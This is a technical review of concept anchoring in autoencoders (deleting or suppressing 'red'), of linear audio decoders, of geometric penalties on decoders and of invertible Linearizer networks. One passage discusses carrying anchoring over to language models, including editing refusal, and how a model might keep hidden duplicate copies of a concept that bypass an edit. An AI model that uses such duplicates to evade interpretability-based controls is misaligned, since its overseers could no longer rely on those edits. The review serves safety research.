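Dividing by the length puts every code on a sphere of radius 1. Without this step, two codes could point equally towards red but have very different lengths, and removing the red part would change one output much more than the other. On the sphere, the size of the red part is the cosine similarity between the code and the red direction. Normalizing removes one dimension, so codes in four-dimensional space lie on a three-dimensional surface, which has just enough dimensions for three colour channels. Anchoring aims only to give a concept a direction, and the sphere rules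 out other kinds of linearity. Doubling z leaves the output unchanged, so the map from z to the output is not homogeneous, and the sum of two codes on the sphere usually lies off it.

The separation penalty stops codes from bunching together, which would make it impossible to edit one colour without affecting its neighbours. The exponent of 100 limits the penalty to very close pairs. Two codes 8 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.99, so their penalty is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. At 18 degrees the cosine is 0.95 and the penalty is 0.006, and at 26 degrees the penalty is 0.00003. Similar colours can therefore stay fairly near each other.

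The anchor penalty ties a concept to a fixed direction v. Fraser and Wielopolski chose v = (1, 0, 0, 0) for red, so the penalty is 0 for a code that points along the first axis, 1 for a code at right angles to it and 2 for a code that points the opposite way. Without an anchor, red could end up in any direction, and that direction could differ between training runs.

Some concepts need more than one direction. Hue, for example, runs in a circle. For these concepts, the subspace penalty confines labelled examples to a few axes without fixing their positions within that subspace. In some runs, Fraser and Wielopolski used it to keep vivid colours in the first two dimensions, where the hues formed a colour wheel. The penalty made the latent space easier to look at, but anchoring red worked without it.

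The two repelling penalties need no labels because they push every example away from a reserved place. The code (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has an anchor penalty of 0.4 and, if the first dimension is reserved, an anti-subspace penalty of 0.36. The anchor and anti-subspace penalties pull examples of red in opposite directions, so their relative weights matter.

### How few labels

To imitate careless labelling of web text, the researchers attached the label "red" at random, with probability

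0.08 × [r(1 − g/2 − b/2)]⁸.

Pure red receives the label 8% of the time. Orange (r = 1, g = 0.5, b = 0) receives it 0.8% of the time, so some labels are wrong. In each training run, about 83 of the 96,064 examples (0.09%) had labels.

The task was easier than that figure suggests, because the 96,064 examples are repeated draws from a grid of only 512 colours. Each colour appeared about 188 times, and pure red, the colour that mattered, received about 15 of the 83 labels. A language model learning an abstract concept would rarely train on the same passage twice, and labelling even 0.1% of its training text would take an enormous number of labels.

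### Projecting out red

Fraser and Wielopolski tried two ways of removing red from the trained network. The reversible one, which they call suppression, subtracts the red part of each code while the network runs:

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v)v.

This turns (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) into (0, 0.8, 0, 0). Pure red sits almost exactly at (1, 0, 0, 0), so suppression leaves a code of nearly zero, and the decoder has little but its own offsets to go on. If those offsets produce middle grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the mean squared error on red is

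⅓[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] = 0.25.

In the model they selected, the measured error was 0.28. The 0.25 figure is an estimate that rests on the guess about grey, although they describe it as a theoretical bound. In three other models from the same project, the errors on red after suppression were 0.23, 0.21 and 0.17.

The formula above removes negative components along v as well as positive ones, so it would also erase colours at the opposite end of the red axis, such as cyan. The detailed version in the paper's appendix acts only on codes with a positive cosine to v, so it leaves cyan unchanged.

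The geometry also predicts that suppression should cause less error for colours further from red. Suppression moves a code by a distance equal to its cosine with v. If the decoder is roughly linear over that distance, the output changes in proportion, so the squared error grows with the square of the cosine. A code 60 degrees from red has a cosine of 0.5 and should have about a quarter of red's error. To test this, the researchers scored each colour's similarity to red from its hue, saturation and brightness. They then measured how much of the variation in error the squared similarity explained, and called this R² the selectivity of the edit. It was 0.99 in the selected model and averaged 0.95 over 60 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

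### Deleting the weights

The permanent edit zeroes the encoder weights and offset that produce the first coordinate, and the decoder weights that read it. The code is scaled to length 1 only after this deletion, which makes the result harder to predict. Suppose the encoder turns pure red into z = (3, 0.3, 0, 0.4). This code points almost straight along the red axis, so the second and fourth coordinates hardly matter. Deletion leaves (0, 0.3, 0, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Scaling then doubles it to (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8), so the output colour now depends on those two coordinates.

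If that colour is random, with each channel spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected error on red is

⅓ E[(1 − r)² + g² + b²] = ⅓(⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) = ⅓.

The measured error was 0.34, close to the predicted average of one third. This match is weak evidence for the theory, because the error of a single random colour has a standard deviation of 0.17 around that average. The error would also be exactly one third if the network output black, yellow or magenta instead of red. It therefore shows that the network can no longer reproduce red, but not what it produces instead.

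Deletion failed in the first design, which used only attraction, because it damaged cyan as badly as red. Nothing had kept other colours off the red axis, and the network had put cyan at the negative end, so zeroing the axis removed both.

| Design | Edit | Added error on red | Added error on cyan | R² of selected model | R² over 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only, 4 dimensions | Suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 ± 0.02 |
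| Attraction only, 4 dimensions | Deletion | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | not reported |
| With repulsion, 5 dimensions | Suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.98 | not reported |
| With repulsion, 5 dimensions | Deletion | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 ± 0.15 |

The project's notebooks show that protecting cyan without damaging other colours took more than one extra penalty. In *Experiment 2.8*, an anti-anchor penalty at (−1, 0, 0, 0) cleared the space opposite red, and cyan survived deletion. But many of the colours pushed out of that half of the sphere moved into the red half. Deletion then damaged yellow, magenta and the greys, and the median error over all colours rose from 0.00001 to 0.044.

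*Experiment 2.9* solved this with a fifth dimension, an extra nonlinear layer in the encoder and decoder, and a subspace penalty that kept greyish colours away from red's axis. The median error after deletion fell to 0.00014. The notebook's explanation is the extra capacity, but the subspace penalty changed at the same time, so one run cannot separate their effects.

That version needed a second set of labels, for the greyish colours. *Experiment 2.10* replaced them with an anti-subspace penalty that pushes everything off the red axis. When this penalty and the anchor opposed each other throughout training, red became too isolated, so deleting it hardly affected orange and other warm colours that contain a good deal of red. Changing the weights over time solved this. The penalty's weight starts at 0.25 and falls to 0.03 by the middle of training, while the anchor's weight rises to 0.15. Training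 first pushes all colours off the axis and then moves red onto it, and red's neighbours follow part of the way.

Fraser and Wielopolski found no good fixed weights for any of their experiments. They tuned the schedules by hand while watching animations of the latent space, which is practical with four or five dimensions but would be much harder with thousands.

Even in the final design, deleting red also affects similar colours. *Experiment 2.9.1* reports that deletion in the selected model added an error of 0.34 on red, 0.14 on orange, 0.12 on pink, 0.02 on yellow and almost nothing on the rest. Some of this is intended, since orange is partly red. Fraser and Wielopolski found that these errors are fitted well by multiplying the error on red by the cube of each colour's similarity to red. Orange has a similarity of ⅔, which cubed is about 0.30, so the rule predicts an error of 0.30 × 0.34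 = 0.10, compared with the measured 0.14. Unlike the square rule for suppression, the cube rule has no derivation, but they suspect that the pattern is caused by scaling the code after deletion.

### The best of 60 runs

For each design, the researchers trained 60 networks that differed only in their random starting point. They discarded every network that another one beat on all their criteria, then chose the one with the highest selectivity from the rest. This selection made little difference for suppression, where nearly all the networks scored close to the best, but it made a large difference for deletion. There, the selected network had an R² of 0.98, while the average was 0.86 and the worst was 0.06. Training a single network would often produce a clean deletion, but not reliably, and training a large language model 60 times to pick the best is impractical.

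Leaving out the anti-anchor made no clear difference. In *Experiment 2.10.1*, 60 networks that used only the anti-subspace penalty for repulsion averaged 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The anti-anchor probably had little further effect once the whole axis was clear.

Fraser and Wielopolski attribute the variation between runs to what remains after the deletion, which scaling magnifies, and suggest replacing the deleted part with a chosen constant. Fraser later tried something similar, making the deletion redirect red to a defined target. Variation between runs was then no longer a problem, according to Fraser's 2026 progress reports on the Manifund funding page *Concept control in transformers with Sparse Concept Anchoring*.

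Deletion may also leave traces that reveal which concept someone removed. In the worked example, red's code shrinks from a length of about 3 to 0.5 before scaling, so anyone with access to the encoder could look for inputs with unusually short codes. Fraser and Wielopolski raise this risk and note that a tidy latent space might make it worse.

A larger gap is that the experiments only compare anchored designs with each other. They lack a control in which the same autoencoder is trained without an anchor, and red is then found by averaging and suppressed. In such a small network, that might work nearly as well, at least for suppression. The results show that an anchored direction can be edited predictably, but not how much of that is due to the anchor.

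Also, both edits only remove a concept. The paper describes a gentler edit that rotates a code away from red and keeps it on the sphere. If codes must be at least 60 degrees from red, (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0), so the decoder still receives a code of the usual length and produces a nearby colour. Nobody has measured steerability in an anchored network.

### What a language model would need

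A language model differs from the colour network in ways that affect every part of the method. Its residual stream vectors do not normally lie on a sphere, although a design called nGPT keeps all its vectors at length 1. It also has many layers, so the researcher must choose which to anchor. Labels would describe whole passages, but each token has its own vector, so Fraser and Wielopolski's first suggestion is to pull the vector of every token in a labelled passage weakly towards the anchor.

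Fraser has since tested several of these points in a small transformer similar to nGPT, with four layers and 64-dimensional vectors. The model learns to complete equations such as "red + blue = purple" from a vocabulary of 216 colours. The progress reports on Manifund describe six experiments whose hypotheses Fraser fixed in advance, several of which failed. In the first experiment, which used an anchor without repulsion, the whole range of colours drifted towards the anchor along with red. Restoring the anti-subspace penalty contained the drift. The penalty again needed a schedule, because a constant weight with the same total effect lost the gradual fall from red to less red colours. The anchor's schedule turned out to be unnecessary.

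The labels in these experiments showed which equations contained red, but not which word was red. Averaging the anchor penalty over all the words would pull "blue", "+" and "=" towards the anchor as hard as "red". Fraser instead used a soft minimum, which gives most weight to the word already closest to the anchor. Once "red" is slightly closer than the other words, it receives more of the pull and moves closer still. In the later experiments, this method identified the red word in each equation, whether it came first or second, and the model mixed colours about as accurately as without an anchor.

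These reports cover only where red ended up. Fraser had not yet tried to suppress or delete it, which is the test that matters for control. The colour autoencoder had to pass everything through four or five numbers, so its decoder could hardly avoid using the anchored axis. A transformer has many more dimensions, so it could satisfy the penalty by writing "red" along the anchor while its later layers use another copy. A probe would still find the concept on the anchor, but removing it there would change little. In ordinary models, Shafran and Geva measured this gap between directions where a concept can be read and directions that affect the output.

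The sphere limits second copies of a concept within the same vector only when the alignment is nearly complete. If a code's cosine with v is exactly 1, all its other coordinates are zero, which leaves no room for a second copy. At a cosine of 0.8, the part of the code at right angles to v has a length of 0.6. Near-complete alignment is reasonable for pure red, which has no other content. But the vector for a token in a passage that contains a lie must also encode the token's meaning, grammar and context, and it would lose them if it aligned fully with a "lie" anchor. Copies can also survive at other tokens and reach later layers through attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* lists such bypasses among the open questions.

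The same post responds to the concern that training on a model's internal vectors teaches it to hide what it represents. It argues that the anchor doesn't punish the model for representing red, but only encourages it to do so in a certain place. This argument about incentives is fair, since the model would gain nothing by hiding red. But the model could still form duplicate representations of red elsewhere simply because they are useful.

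Fraser also claims that anchoring lets people use the geometry to bound an edit's side effects before making it. Gradient routing, the closest rival, instead uses masks so that labelled examples update only chosen parts of the network, and researchers then measure the side effects by experiment. The claim has some support for suppression in the colour network, because the square rule came from the geometry and fitted well. But the rule is an approximation for a smooth decoder, and a guaranteed bound would also require a limit on how sharply the decoder's output can change. In a transformer, many nonlinear layers separate an edit from the output, so the same calculation would give a much looser bound.

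Fraser next plans to suppress anchored concepts in the small transformer, and to anchor operations such as addition as well as colours. A further experiment would have the model judge whether equations are correct, to test whether suppression can stop it from completing certain kinds of equation while it still recognises correct ones. After that, Fraser plans to anchor sentiment, formality and refusal in a small language model.

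## Training decoders so that arithmetic on codes carries over to outputs

Anchoring gives a concept a direction, but predicting the result of adding two codes requires the whole decoder to be close to linear, so that scaling a code scales its output and adding two codes adds their outputs. These operations are useful for sound, because scaling a waveform changes its volume and adding two waveforms plays them together. With a linear decoder, a sound engineer could mix tracks by adding their short codes and decoding only the result. Scaling and adding are less useful for images, because the sum of two photographs is a double exposure. People who edit images usually want to interpolate, moving in small steps from one code to another through a series of plausible pictures. Audio researchers have trained decoders to preserve addition, while image researchers have mostly used penalties that control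 how the output changes when the code does.

### Why a decoder needs both halves of linearity

A decoder that preserves scaling does not necessarily preserve addition. Multiplying a number by a positive factor multiplies its absolute value by the same factor, but |1| + |−1| = 2, while |1 − 1| = 0. ReLU layers without offsets also preserve positive scaling but not addition, since ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) = 1 and ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. Such a decoder would set the volume of each audio track correctly, but adding the tracks' codes would not produce the correct mix.

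In theory, additivity is enough by itself. If f(z + z′) = f(z) + f(z′) for all codes, then f(2z) = 2f(z), and continuity extends this to every factor. But training makes a decoder only approximately additive, and only for codes like those in its examples. The sum of two codes may be larger than any code the decoder has met, so it is easier to train a condition on averages:

f(½(z + z′)) = ½(f(z) + f(z′)).

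This condition allows an offset. For example, f(z) = z + 1 satisfies it, although f(1) + f(1) = 4 and f(2) = 3. Homogeneity rules out the offset, and the two conditions together give additivity:

f(z + z′) = 2f(½(z + z′)) = f(z) + f(z′).

### Training an audio decoder to add

*Learning Linearity in Audio Consistency Autoencoders via Implicit Regularization* (Torres, Moussallam and Meseguer-Brocal, 2025) trained a model of music and speech to meet both conditions. A consistency autoencoder has an ordinary encoder and a decoder that removes noise. The decoder turns pure noise into sound in one step, guided by a code 64 times smaller than the recording. In ordinary training, the decoder receives a noisy version of a recording x together with the code of x, and has to recover x.

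The method changed only how codes were paired with targets and left the network and the loss as they were. For homogeneity, it multiplied the code of x by a random gain a between 0 and 3 and made a·x the target. The network never receives a, so it has to infer the volume from the size of the code. The range of gains narrowed during training, and the last tenth of training used no gain. For additivity, the target was the average of two recordings u and v, and the decoder received the average of their codes instead of the code of the mixture.

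As a control, they retrained the same network on the same data, including the rescaled recordings and the mixtures, but always gave the decoder a sound's own code. Any difference therefore comes from the pairing and not from more varied data. They ran four tests of linearity:

| Property | Encoder error | Decoder outputs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneity | ‖Enc(a·x) − a·Enc(x)‖ / ‖a·Enc(x)‖ | Dec(a·z) and a·Dec(z) |
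| Additivity | ‖Enc(Σsᵢ) − ΣEnc(sᵢ)‖ / ‖Enc(Σsᵢ)‖ | Dec(ΣEnc(sᵢ)) and Dec(Enc(Σsᵢ)) |

The sounds sᵢ were the vocals, bass, drums and remaining instruments of a song. The researchers compared decoded sounds using a spectral distance, which measures how much two sounds differ in strength at each frequency and ignores phase, the exact timing of each wave. Lower values are better in every row below.

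| Measurement | Control | Linear version | Stable Audio autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, spectral distance | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.72 |
| Homogeneity, encoder error | 8.52 | 0.69 | 4.59 |
| Homogeneity, spectral distance | 2.27 | 1.37 | 3.03 |
| Additivity, encoder error | 2.73 | 0.60 | 1.71 |
| Additivity, spectral distance | 5.21 | 0.99 | 5.38 |
| Vocals by subtraction, spectral distance | 3.49 | 1.23 | 3.08 |
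| Bass by subtraction, spectral distance | 39.56 | 1.58 | 323.26 |

The model trained for linearity reconstructed recordings almost as accurately as the control model. The Stable Audio autoencoder, an existing model with a different design and training procedure, reproduces recordings more accurately but does much worse when its codes are scaled or added.

Torres and colleagues extracted an instrument s from a mix by decoding Enc(mix) − Enc(mix − s). This worked even though they had trained only with positive gains. The average of z and −z is zero, so a decoder that meets the averaging condition and turns a zero code into silence must also satisfy f(−z) = −f(z). Subtraction is only a test of the decoder, because it requires a recording of everything except the instrument, and anyone with that recording can subtract the waveforms directly.

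The model is far from exactly linear. An encoder error of 0.60 means that the code of a mixture differs from the sum of its parts' codes by 60% of the mixture code's length. The decoded sounds match more closely. The spectral distance for added codes is 0.99, about the same as the distance between a song and its ordinary reconstruction (1.00). The waveform error in the addition test has roughly three quarters of the signal's power, but the model was never trained to recover exact phase, and its ordinary reconstructions of the same songs have even larger waveform errors. The evidence therefore supports edits that only need to sound right, but not edits that need an accurate waveform.

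The spectral distance for addition was 1.68 when the researchers trained with gains but not averaged codes, and 4.24 when they trained with averaged codes but not gains. They were surprised that gains helped addition more than averages did. One likely reason is that the sum of four codes is four times their average, and a decoder trained without gains has not been trained on codes that large. The researchers also conclude that gains alone help separation much more than averages alone, but their results are mixed. Gains gave better spectral distances for bass and drums, while averages gave better waveform scores for all four sources.

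### What ordinary audio codes already allow

Some arithmetic works without any such training. In *On the Geometry of Music Bandwidth Extension in Latent Spaces of Audio Codecs*, Koops, Tan and Quinton (2026) used four existing audio autoencoders to try to restore the high frequencies missing from muffled recordings. They averaged the differences between the codes of full and muffled recordings, as for a steering vector, and added the result to the codes of new muffled recordings. On classical themes with everything above 4 kHz removed, this method scored 3.45 for perceptual quality with a Stable Audio autoencoder, compared with 2.55 for one version of a restoration model with 565 million parameters. The large model scored much better on spectral accuracy, so the vector restores a recording's general brightness but misses much of its detail.

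Eight pairs were enough to estimate the vector. In three of the four autoencoders, the individual differences had an average cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the vector. The similarity was only about 0.6 for removing noise and about 0.3 for removing reverberation, and those edits helped less. Vectors for different cut-off frequencies also differed, with cosine similarities of 0.19 to 0.43 in the Stable Audio model. But high alignment was not necessary. In EnCodec, the fourth autoencoder, the average similarity was 0.48, yet the vector reduced spectral error nearly as much as in the Stable Audio model.

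A Stable Audio autoencoder has an almost perfectly consistent direction for missing high frequencies, even though one such autoencoder failed the addition test of Torres and colleagues. Ordinary training supplies the concept direction needed to restore a muffled recording, but mixing any two sounds requires an additive decoder, and the special training made a large difference to mixing. Koops and colleagues leave open whether training could give noise or reverberation an equally simple direction.

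### Penalties on how the output moves

The older penalties for images constrain small steps. If J(z) is the Jacobian, the matrix of the decoder's first derivatives at z, a small step δ changes the output by about J(z)δ. A linear decoder has the same J everywhere. The penalties require less than that:

| Penalty | Formula | Lowest when |
|---|---|---|
| Path length | E(‖Jᵀy‖ − a)² | small steps of equal length change the output by equal amounts |
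| Hessian | Σ Hᵢⱼ² over i ≠ j | the effect of changing one coordinate does not depend on the others |
| Isometry | E(‖Ju‖ − 1)² | the output moves exactly as far as the code in every small step |
| Scaled isometry | E Σ(1 − λᵢ/λ̄)² | the output moves as far as the code, times one constant factor |

Here E is an average over codes and random vectors, y is an image of random noise, a is a running average of the lengths ‖Jᵀy‖, and u is a random step of length 1. H is the matrix of second derivatives of one output number. The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ, which give the squared stretch in each direction, and λ̄ is their average over all codes.

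In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) used the path-length penalty to train StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns random codes into photographic images. A GAN's generator trains against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The researchers had noticed that images looked better when small steps in the code caused small visible changes. Perceptual path length measures the size of these changes. Adding the penalty reduced the average path length from 158 to 123 for faces without affecting image quality. For cars, it reduced the average from 982 to 651 but made image quality worse, raising FID, a standard error score, from 2.83 to 3.43.

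The main benefit for editing was that people could find a code for an existing image, which they need to do before changing it. The finished StyleGAN2 could reproduce its own images almost perfectly from recovered codes, while the original StyleGAN often got the background wrong. StyleGAN2's reconstructions of real photographs still differed clearly from the originals. Karras and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smoother generator, but the two systems they compared also differed in other ways.

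The Hessian penalty comes closer to addition. Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, wanted each coordinate of a code to control one thing. If all the off-diagonal second derivatives are zero everywhere, each output number is a sum of functions of single coordinates:

G(z) = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + … + gₙ(zₙ).

When the penalty is zero, edits to different coordinates add exactly, but repeated edits to the same coordinate may not. For example, G(z) = z³ has no off-diagonal terms, so its penalty is zero, yet moving z from 0 to 1 increases the output by 1 and moving it from 1 to 2 increases the output by 7.

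Computing all the second derivatives would be slow, so the method takes random vectors v of 1s and −1s and measures the variance of vᵀHv across them. With two coordinates, v = (1, 1) gives H₁₁ + H₂₂ + 2H₁₂, while v = (1, −1) gives H₁₁ + H₂₂ − 2H₁₂. These differ only if H₁₂ is not zero. The variance equals twice the sum in the table, and two random vectors per training step are usually enough to estimate it.

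Peebles and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator with this penalty on a mixture of shoe photographs and outline drawings. One coordinate then switched the output between drawing and photograph, always as it crossed zero, and another changed the height of the shoe without affecting that switch. The same generator without the penalty had no such coordinate. Compared with a generator trained for equally long without the penalty, perceptual path length fell from 3,154 to 554, but FID worsened from 10.8 to 17.3. Separation was incomplete in scenes with two objects, where one coordinate changed the colour of both although the colours were independent in the data. A generator can also lower the penalty by ignoring parts of the code, which helps if the code has spare coordinates but otherwise does harm.

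Isometry penalties come from work on autoencoders. *Isometric Autoencoders* (Gropp, Atzmon and Lipman, 2020) combined the isometry penalty on the decoder with a matching one on the encoder, which pushes the encoder to map each input to the code of the nearest point the decoder can produce. To test this on points from curved surfaces, they laid a grid over the latent space and measured the ratio between each edge's lengths before and after decoding. With the average ratio set to 1, the standard deviation for a Swiss roll (a curled-up sheet) was 0.02, against 1.63 without the penalty. On images, the reconstruction error was slightly lower for digits and faces and slightly higher for a dataset of small photographs.

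Chen, Klushyn and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Flat Latent Manifolds with VAEs*, applied a similar idea to variational autoencoders, whose encoders produce a range of possible codes for each input. They wanted straight-line distance between codes to reflect similarity between inputs, and on a video-tracking benchmark their unsupervised method came close to the best supervised ones. In 2022, Lee, Yoon, Son and Park proposed a scaled-isometry penalty, which leaves the overall scale free. *A Geometric Perspective on Autoencoders* (2023) explains that any isometry penalty limits the surfaces a decoder can reproduce. The latent space is flat, and bending it without stretching produces only surfaces that could be flattened again, such as a cylinder but not a sphere. The results of Gropp and colleagues fit this, with an error of 0.07 on part of a sphere, more than twice as high as on the curled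 sheets.

### The rolled sheet

A decoder can satisfy every penalty in the table and still not add. Suppose it rolls a flat sheet into a cylinder:

f(s, t) = (cos s, sin s, t).

Rolling paper does not stretch it, so JᵀJ is the identity matrix everywhere. The off-diagonal second derivatives are zero because s affects only the first two outputs and t only the third. Even so, doubling a code does not double its output. The code (π/2, 0) decodes to (0, 1, 0), but the doubled code (π, 0) decodes to (−1, 0, 0) rather than (0, 2, 0).

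This failure affects steering as well as mixing. A small increase in s raises the second output at s = 0 but lowers it by the same amount at s = π. A concept direction requires both the size and the direction of an edit's effect to be fixed, but the penalties fix only the size.

The cylinder also shows that adding and interpolating are different aims. The codes (0, 0) and (π, 0) decode to opposite sides of the cylinder. The midpoint of the codes decodes to (0, 1, 0), which is on the surface, but the average of the two outputs is (0, 0, 0), which is inside the cylinder. If the surface represents plausible faces, the distance-preserving decoder gradually turns one face into another, whereas a linear decoder fades one picture into the other. Linear decoders suit sound because a mixture of two sounds is also a realistic sound.

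### What recent work has made of the penalties

Isometry penalties are still in use where people move around in a latent space or search it. *LEGO* (2026) uses one to compress humanoid robot designs into two numbers, so that an optimiser can search for better designs in an undistorted space. Palma, Rybakov and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation*, use a version for gene activity, where biologists often model a cell's development as a straight line between codes. Their penalty is

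‖M(z) − αI‖²,

where M(z) measures how quickly the predicted distribution of gene counts changes in each direction, I is the identity matrix and α is a scale that the network learns.

To test interpolation, Palma and colleagues withheld some time points and predicted the cells at those times. The penalty reduced the distance between predicted and real cells, measured in gene activity, from 43.4 to 42.0 in one dataset and from 103.3 to 97.1 in another. Distances in the latent space fell more, by 26% and 21%, but that comparison is less reliable because the penalty can change the scale of the space. In a third dataset, from the developing pancreas, the penalty helped identify all six known final cell types, while the same model without it found five. The researchers warn that the method may not suit repeating processes such as the cell cycle.

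Closed loops cannot fit in a flat space without distortion. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) uses an autoencoder trained to be as flat and distance-preserving as possible on pictures of a rotating toy cow. Rotations have three degrees of freedom, but the codes spread over six dimensions. The researchers compute both curved and straight paths through the codes.

A smoother decoder can also make other tasks harder. Osipov (2026), in *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics*, trained autoencoders on a simulated substance that spreads, drifts and reacts, and trained a second network to predict how the codes change. The error in the output is at most the reconstruction error plus the error in the code times the decoder's greatest stretch, so a penalty that limits stretching should help. The isometry penalty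 reduced the typical stretch from 3.38 to 1.00, but the error in the code rose from 1.16 to 4.07, and the average relative error over 320 steps rose by 0.028.

Much of that last increase comes from a change of scale. A decoder that stretches 3.38 times less needs codes 3.38 times further apart, which would turn an error of 1.16 into 3.9. The smaller stretch therefore brought no net benefit, but this alone doesn't explain why predictions got worse. The reason may be that the learned rule of change responded much more unevenly to different directions. The ratio of its strongest to weakest response, which doesn't depend on overall scale, was 407 instead of 145.

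Osipov also tried a curvature penalty, which compares J at nearby codes:

E‖(J(z + εv)v − J(z)v) / ε‖².

Unlike the others, this penalty rules out the rolled sheet, because it is zero for every code and direction only if the decoder is a matrix plus an offset. It too made predictions worse, by 0.024. The stretch fell to 1.57, so the network may have reduced the penalty partly by spreading the codes out, which makes any decoder look flatter. The experiment shows that a smooth decoder can come with codes whose changes are harder to predict, which is why methods for straight paths over time penalize the sequence of codes instead. It covers only one equation and two autoencoders per method, so it doesn't show that a more linear decoder always hurts prediction.

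### Testing a trained decoder

Invertible networks can provide built-in linearity, but a decoder without it needs testing after training. The formulas of Torres and colleagues for testing homogeneity and additivity work with any autoencoder. Subtracting the output for a zero code first shows whether a failure is only an offset. The test codes should come from new data and cover the scales that people will use, because a decoder that handles averages may fail on sums. If the decoder starts from noise, both sides of a comparison should use the same noise. The test should also measure reconstruction, because a decoder that always outputs silence would pass the linearity tests.

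The right test for interpolation depends on its purpose. The test for mixing compares the output at the midpoint of two codes with the average of their outputs. On the rolled sheet, these are 1 apart for opposite points. The test for gradual change checks whether the midpoint looks like real data and whether equal steps produce equal changes. Palma and colleagues use two measures to check that equal steps produce equal changes. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of M(z) is 1 when all directions stretch equally, and the variance of M(z) across codes is zero when the stretch is the same everywhere.

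Neither measure shows whether an edit has the same effect from different starting points. For steering, the most direct test is to add the same vector v to two distant codes, z and z′, and calculate the cosine similarity between the resulting changes, f(z + v) − f(z) and f(z′ + v) − f(z′). A linear decoder always scores 1. The rolled sheet preserves every small distance, but it scores −1 when the same step in s is taken from opposite sides of the roll.

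## Placing a linear map between invertible networks

Training makes a decoder only roughly additive, but a network can be exactly linear for every input if its designers redefine addition and scaling to suit it. The design puts a matrix between two invertible networks. The first network converts the input into new coordinates, the matrix multiplies the result, and the second network converts it back. This makes some calculations much faster, but the design alone doesn't make any direction correspond to a concept.

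### A layer that can be undone

Most layers lose information. A ReLU turns both −1 and −2 into 0, so nobody can recover the input from the output. Invertible networks avoid this, usually by stacking coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, leaves x₁ as it is, and uses it to rescale and shift x₂:

y₁ = x₁

y₂ = x₂ · s(x₁) + t(x₁).

Here s and t can be any networks, as long as s is always positive. To run the layer backwards, we read x₁ from y₁, compute s and t again, and solve for the other half:

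x₂ = (y₂ − t(x₁)) / s(x₁).

Suppose s(x₁) = 1 + x₁² and t(x₁) = 3x₁. The layer maps the input (2, 1) to (2, 1 × 5 + 6) = (2, 11). To invert it, we compute s = 5 and t = 6 from x₁ = 2, then recover x₂ = (11 − 6)/5 = 1. The function s is not invertible, since it gives 5 for both 2 and −2, but the layer still is, because inverting it only requires evaluating s forwards. Later layers swap or mix the halves so that the stack can change every coordinate. The output must have as many dimensions as the input, which takes a lot of computation for images.

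### Linearity under a different addition

Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, call their design the Linearizer:

f(x) = g₂⁻¹(A g₁(x)).

Here g₁ and g₂ are invertible networks and A is a matrix, and training adjusts all three together. Each invertible network g defines a new addition and a new scaling:

u ⊕ v = g⁻¹(g(u) + g(v))

c ⊙ u = g⁻¹(c · g(u)).

Inputs use the operations defined by g₁, and outputs use those defined by g₂. Applying g₂ to both sides of the definition of f gives g₂(f(u)) = A g₁(u), and linearity follows:

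f(u ⊕ v) = g₂⁻¹(A g₁(u) + A g₁(v)) = g₂⁻¹(g₂(f(u)) + g₂(f(v))) = f(u) ⊕ f(v)

f(c ⊙ u) = g₂⁻¹(c · A g₁(u)) = c ⊙ f(u).

For example, if g₁ and g₂ are both the logarithm on positive numbers and A = 2, then f(x) = exp(2 log x) = x². The new addition is ordinary multiplication, since u ⊕ v = exp(log u + log v) = uv, and the new scaling is c ⊙ u = uᶜ. Squaring is linear under these operations, so f(2 ⊕ 3) = f(6) = 36 = 4 × 9 = f(2) ⊕ f(3), and f(3 ⊙ 2) = f(8) = 64 = 4³ = 3 ⊙ f(2).

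Squaring is still not linear for ordinary addition, since f(2 + 3) = 25 but f(2) + f(3) = 13. A Linearizer therefore can't replace the additive audio decoders, which work with ordinary addition.

### What the matrix makes possible

Many calculations that are hard for a neural network become calculations on A. If both sides share the same g, applying f three times is the same as applying it once with A³. In the example, A³ = 8, and squaring a number x three times gives x⁸. Replacing A with its pseudo-inverse, the matrix that undoes A as far as possible, gives the pseudo-inverse of f, which in the example is the square root. The singular values of A, which measure how much it stretches each of a set of perpendicular directions, become the singular values of f.

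Berman and colleagues used repeated application to speed up flow matching, a way of generating images that moves random noise towards a picture in many small steps. A network normally has to run at every step to predict the direction of movement. With a Linearizer whose matrix Aₜ depends on the time t, a step of size Δt only multiplies g(x) by I + Δt·Aₜ. Each step ends with g⁻¹ and the next begins with g, so the two cancel, and the whole sequence reduces to one matrix:

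B = (I + Δt·Aₜ at the last step) × … × (I + Δt·Aₜ at the first step)

image = g⁻¹(B g(noise)).

Berman and colleagues compute B once, after training, and generating an image then takes a single pass. The cancellation requires g to be the same at every time. They state that g does not receive t, but their appendix lists t as an input to g's coupling layers.

On small pictures of faces and handwritten digits, the one-step and multi-step images were nearly identical, with a mean squared difference of 0.0003. For faces, collapsing 1,000 steps instead of 100 followed the path more accurately and improved FID from 131 to 123, without adding computation when generating an image. The shortcut therefore preserves the model's image quality, but these scores are poor, and Berman and colleagues acknowledge that the best generators do much better.

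The pseudo-inverse lets the generator run backwards, from a real picture to its code. Reconstructed faces had a signal-to-noise ratio of 33.4 decibels, which means a typical error of about 2% of the brightness range. Berman and colleagues also interpolated between the codes of real faces, and the intermediate codes decoded to in-between faces.

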